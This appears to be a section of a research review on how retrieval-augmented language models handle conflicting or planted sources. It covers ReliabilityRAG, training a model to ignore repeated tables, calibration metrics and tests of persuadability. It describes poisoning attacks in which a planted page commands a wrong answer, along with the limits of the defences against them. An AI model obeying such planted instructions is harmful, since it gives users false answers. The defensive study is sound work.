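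RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, combines the answers by a majority vote on keywords or on the probabilities of the next token. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, point out that this loses a lot of information, because free text is hard to put to a vote. Their own method looks for the largest group of pages that don't contradict each other:

1. A language model answers the question from each page alone. The system drops pages that produce "I don't know".

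2. A second program compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.

3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no marked pair. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.

4. The model writes the final answer from the pages in that set.

If pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are pages 1, 2 and 5, the system keeps page 3 and drops page 5. It uses the search engine's ranking as a proxy for reliability, but only to choose between consistent sets of the same size, so it still prefers three consistent pages from the bottom of the list to two from the top.

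The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that the chosen set is very unlikely to contain a planted page. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved pages grows, on these conditions:

- The attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved pages.

- The false-alarm rate, at which the program reports a contradiction between two honest answers, is below μ/m. Here m is the number of honest pages and μ is a constant below 1/2.

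- The miss rate, at which it overlooks a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one, is below ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em), where δ is between 0 and 1 and e is about 2.718.

With ten pages, two of them planted, the false-alarm rate must be below 6.25% even with the most generous μ, and the miss rate must then be below 13.8%. Shen and colleagues use a program that is right 91.2% of the time on a standard test and 70.2% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. Those error rates, 8.8% and 29.8%, include other kinds of mistake, so the conditions could still hold, but there is little reason to think they do. The limit on false alarms also gets lower as pages are added. A program with a false-alarm rate of 1% would exceed it at 50 honest pages, although the theorem applies only when the number of pages is large enough. If the program made no mistakes, the method would keep exactly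 the honest pages whenever they were the majority.

"Honest" in this theorem means that the attacker hasn't altered the page, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary errors. It also doesn't cover data voids, where planted pages may make up most of the search results. Dropping the "I don't know" pages can create the same situation. If two of ten pages are planted and six honest ones don't address the question, the planted pages make up half of what remains. The proof also assumes that a planted answer contradicts the honest ones, but an invented restaurant added to a list of real ones may not contradict any of them.

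In experiments, the method did well against a single planted page. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions when one of ten retrieved pages contained a command to give a wrong answer.

| Method | No attack | Top-ranked page planted | Lowest-ranked page planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

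Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern when the planted page stated a falsehood instead of giving a command. ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG was greatest for long answers. When there was no attack, RobustRAG scored 61.2 out of 100 on a biography-writing task, ReliabilityRAG 80.1 and plain RAG 81.0.

Checking every possible set becomes impractical with many pages, so a second version draws 20 random samples of two pages each from a list of 50 and checks whether the 20 answers are consistent. Each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, which gives rank a much stronger effect. The top page appears in at least one sample 99% of the time, and the last page only about 2% of the time. The team found that this version still performed decently when an attacker controlled the lowest-ranked 40% of the pages. Those 20 pages together have under 4% of the sampling weight,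 so the test shows how well the method ignores low-ranked pages more than how well it resists a large attack.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Counting consistent pages doesn't solve the problem of copies, because five copies of a falsehood are perfectly consistent. Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating a table made models abandon their usual preference for government agencies, tried to train the habit out of Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a student to match it:

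loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger term trains the student to answer a question that comes with a repeated table the way the teacher answers it when the table appears only once. The smaller term keeps the student's other answers from drifting.

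The training used newspapers and named individuals, while the tests used government agencies and social media users, so the student couldn't simply have memorised how to treat the sources in the tests. The team also told the student to consider the credibility of sources. The table gives averages over seven runs, in percentage points. The effect of repetition is how far repeating a table shifted the source preference.

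| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for government, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences. In the second comparison, the preference was small to begin with and nearly tripled, so it was not really preserved.

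This remedy makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, whether or not those were right. It may also make the model respond less to real confirmation. After training, the model treated two tables from two users more like one table that named both, but if the users had reported independently, their agreement should count as some evidence. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked on these identical tables, but they argue that real documents are harder to match and that a system shouldn't delete them without considering their source.

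The same training could in principle be used to teach calibration. When the sources' reliability is known, the model could be trained to output the probability given by Bayes' rule instead of the teacher's answer. Schuster and colleagues did not try this.

### What developers' written rules settle

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, and says that the document plays a crucial role in training.

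*On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, summarises their order of authority as platform, developers, users and then guidelines, with the model ignoring untrusted data by default. This order ranks instructions, so a model could follow it perfectly and still repeat a false figure from a web page.

Rules about claims would face the problem that models don't reliably follow such instructions. In the SMeL Test, models were explicitly told to discard untrustworthy sources and often used them anyway. A written rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but finding out how closely the model's trust follows it requires measurement. Rules also may not cover every product built on a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that customisation should never override principles above the "guideline" level, but it only encourages outside developers to follow this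 and does not require it.

### How to measure calibration

Comparing how often a model follows each source with how often that source is right is the wrong way to measure calibration. Suppose sources A and B independently answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely to be true. A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. They contradict each other on 420 questions, where A is right 360 times and B 60 times.

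A system that has to pick one answer should follow A every time, which gives it 360 correct answers. If it followed A in only 86% of the conflicts, to match how often A is right in them, it would get about 317 right. Always following A is therefore not a sign of overtrust, but giving A's answer a probability above 86% is.

The *Brier score* measures the error in such probabilities. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the system assigned to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better.

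| Probability given to A's answer | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 of 420 | 0.189 |
| 86% | 360 of 420 | 0.122 |
| 99% | 360 of 420 | 0.140 |

All three systems choose the same answers, so counting correct answers doesn't distinguish them. Most of the methods in this section have been tested only this way.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still trust individual sources too much or too little. Suppose it receives equal numbers of claims from source A, which is right 90% of the time, and source B, which is right 60% of the time. The claims come one at a time, and the model is always 75% confident in them. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but it undertrusts A by 15 points and overtrusts B by 15. Researchers therefore have to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each source, and ideally for each subject. This requires many checked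 claims, because with only 100 from a source that is right 90% of the time, chance alone can easily move the measured accuracy by six points in either direction.

Users mostly see sentences and not probabilities, so it also matters whether an answer admits that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into separate claims and check each against every retrieved document. For each claim they calculate

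contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and average the results, with lower scores being better. An answer that reports both sides of a dispute counts as supported by both, so it scores well. Asking models for balanced answers changed little. GPT-5.4-Mini's score went from 0.146 to 0.141 with the strongest such request.

This score measures candour about disagreement but ignores reliability. A claim scores 0.1 whether nine encyclopaedias support it and one rumour site contradicts it, or nine rumour sites support it and one encyclopaedia contradicts it. A model trained to lower the score could learn to mention every dispute, even when one side is almost certainly wrong. Liu and colleagues could weight each document, for example by the logarithm of its reliability odds, but they would then need the reliability estimates.

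### Telling discernment from persuadability

A model may score better on conflicts only because it follows documents more readily. *Context-aware decoding*, for example, compares a model's predictions with and without a document and boosts the words that the document makes more likely. Huang notes that if the document contains a wrong date, the method may boost that date.

Huang proposes pairing each question with different kinds of evidence, such as a true update, a plausible false one and a document that doesn't settle the matter. The test would count separately how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. Another version of each question would include an instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document, so the correct response would be to follow the falsehood.

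A simple form of this test would use 200 questions on which the model's first answer differs from the document's. The document is right in 100 cases and the model in the other 100. These results are invented to show how the scoring works:

| Model | Switches when the document is right | Switches when the document is wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the document | 100 | 100 | 50% |
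| Never follows it | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Before a change in training | 60 | 20 | 70% |
| Afterwards, if more persuadable | 85 | 45 | 70% |
| Afterwards, if more discerning | 85 | 20 | 82.5% |

On a test with only correct documents, the persuadable model would gain the same 25 points as the discerning one. With equal numbers of right and wrong documents, a model that always trusts them and a model that always distrusts them both score 50%.

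To test trust in sources, the documents also need named sources whose reliability is fixed in advance. Half could come from a source that is right 90% of the time and half from one that is right 10% of the time, so that half the documents are right overall. A model that followed only the good source would score 90%. To score higher, it would have to recognize from the content some of the cases where the good source was wrong. Huang also recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively the claim is written, because otherwise a model that responds to polished prose could pass the test.

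### The cost to sources that are right and little known

Even when the scores are exact, a system that reports only the more reliable source's answer leaves out the correct answer whenever the weaker source is right. In the example with A and B, B was right on 60 of the 420 disputed questions. If the system instead reports A's answer as likely and mentions that B disagrees, a reader who needs certainty can look further.

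The disadvantage is greater for a source without a record, because the system may treat a lack of evidence as evidence of unreliability. With the scores that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose, a page of unknown origin has to be about 2.6 times as similar to the question as a government page to rank equally. A new specialist site might not appear even if it is more accurate on its subject than the government page.

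A source that never appears also has little chance to improve its score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted the scores after every question, using labels that showed which documents were relevant. After ten questions, the score of government pages had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, and that of peer-reviewed research from 0.95 to 1.00. The scores of blogs, user posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources had not changed, because none of these sources had reached the top five. The gap between the established sources and the others had therefore widened without any new evidence about the others.

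A developer could reserve one of the five places for a source with a short record, or check a sample of each new site's claims. By the beta formula, 20 checked claims, all true, would raise a newcomer's score from 0.50 to 0.95. An attacker can exploit either method, so the safety of the reserved place depends on how the model uses the page. If a source is as likely to be wrong as right, its yes-or-no claim shouldn't change a calibrated model's answer, and the page only takes up space. A model that tends to accept whatever it reads needs a strict filter, which will also remove small sources that are correct. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, the model trained to use credibility labels did better than standard models that were given only the higher-rated documents. Its training may explain part of that lead, but the result fits the team's argument that discarding low-rated documents also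 discards useful information.
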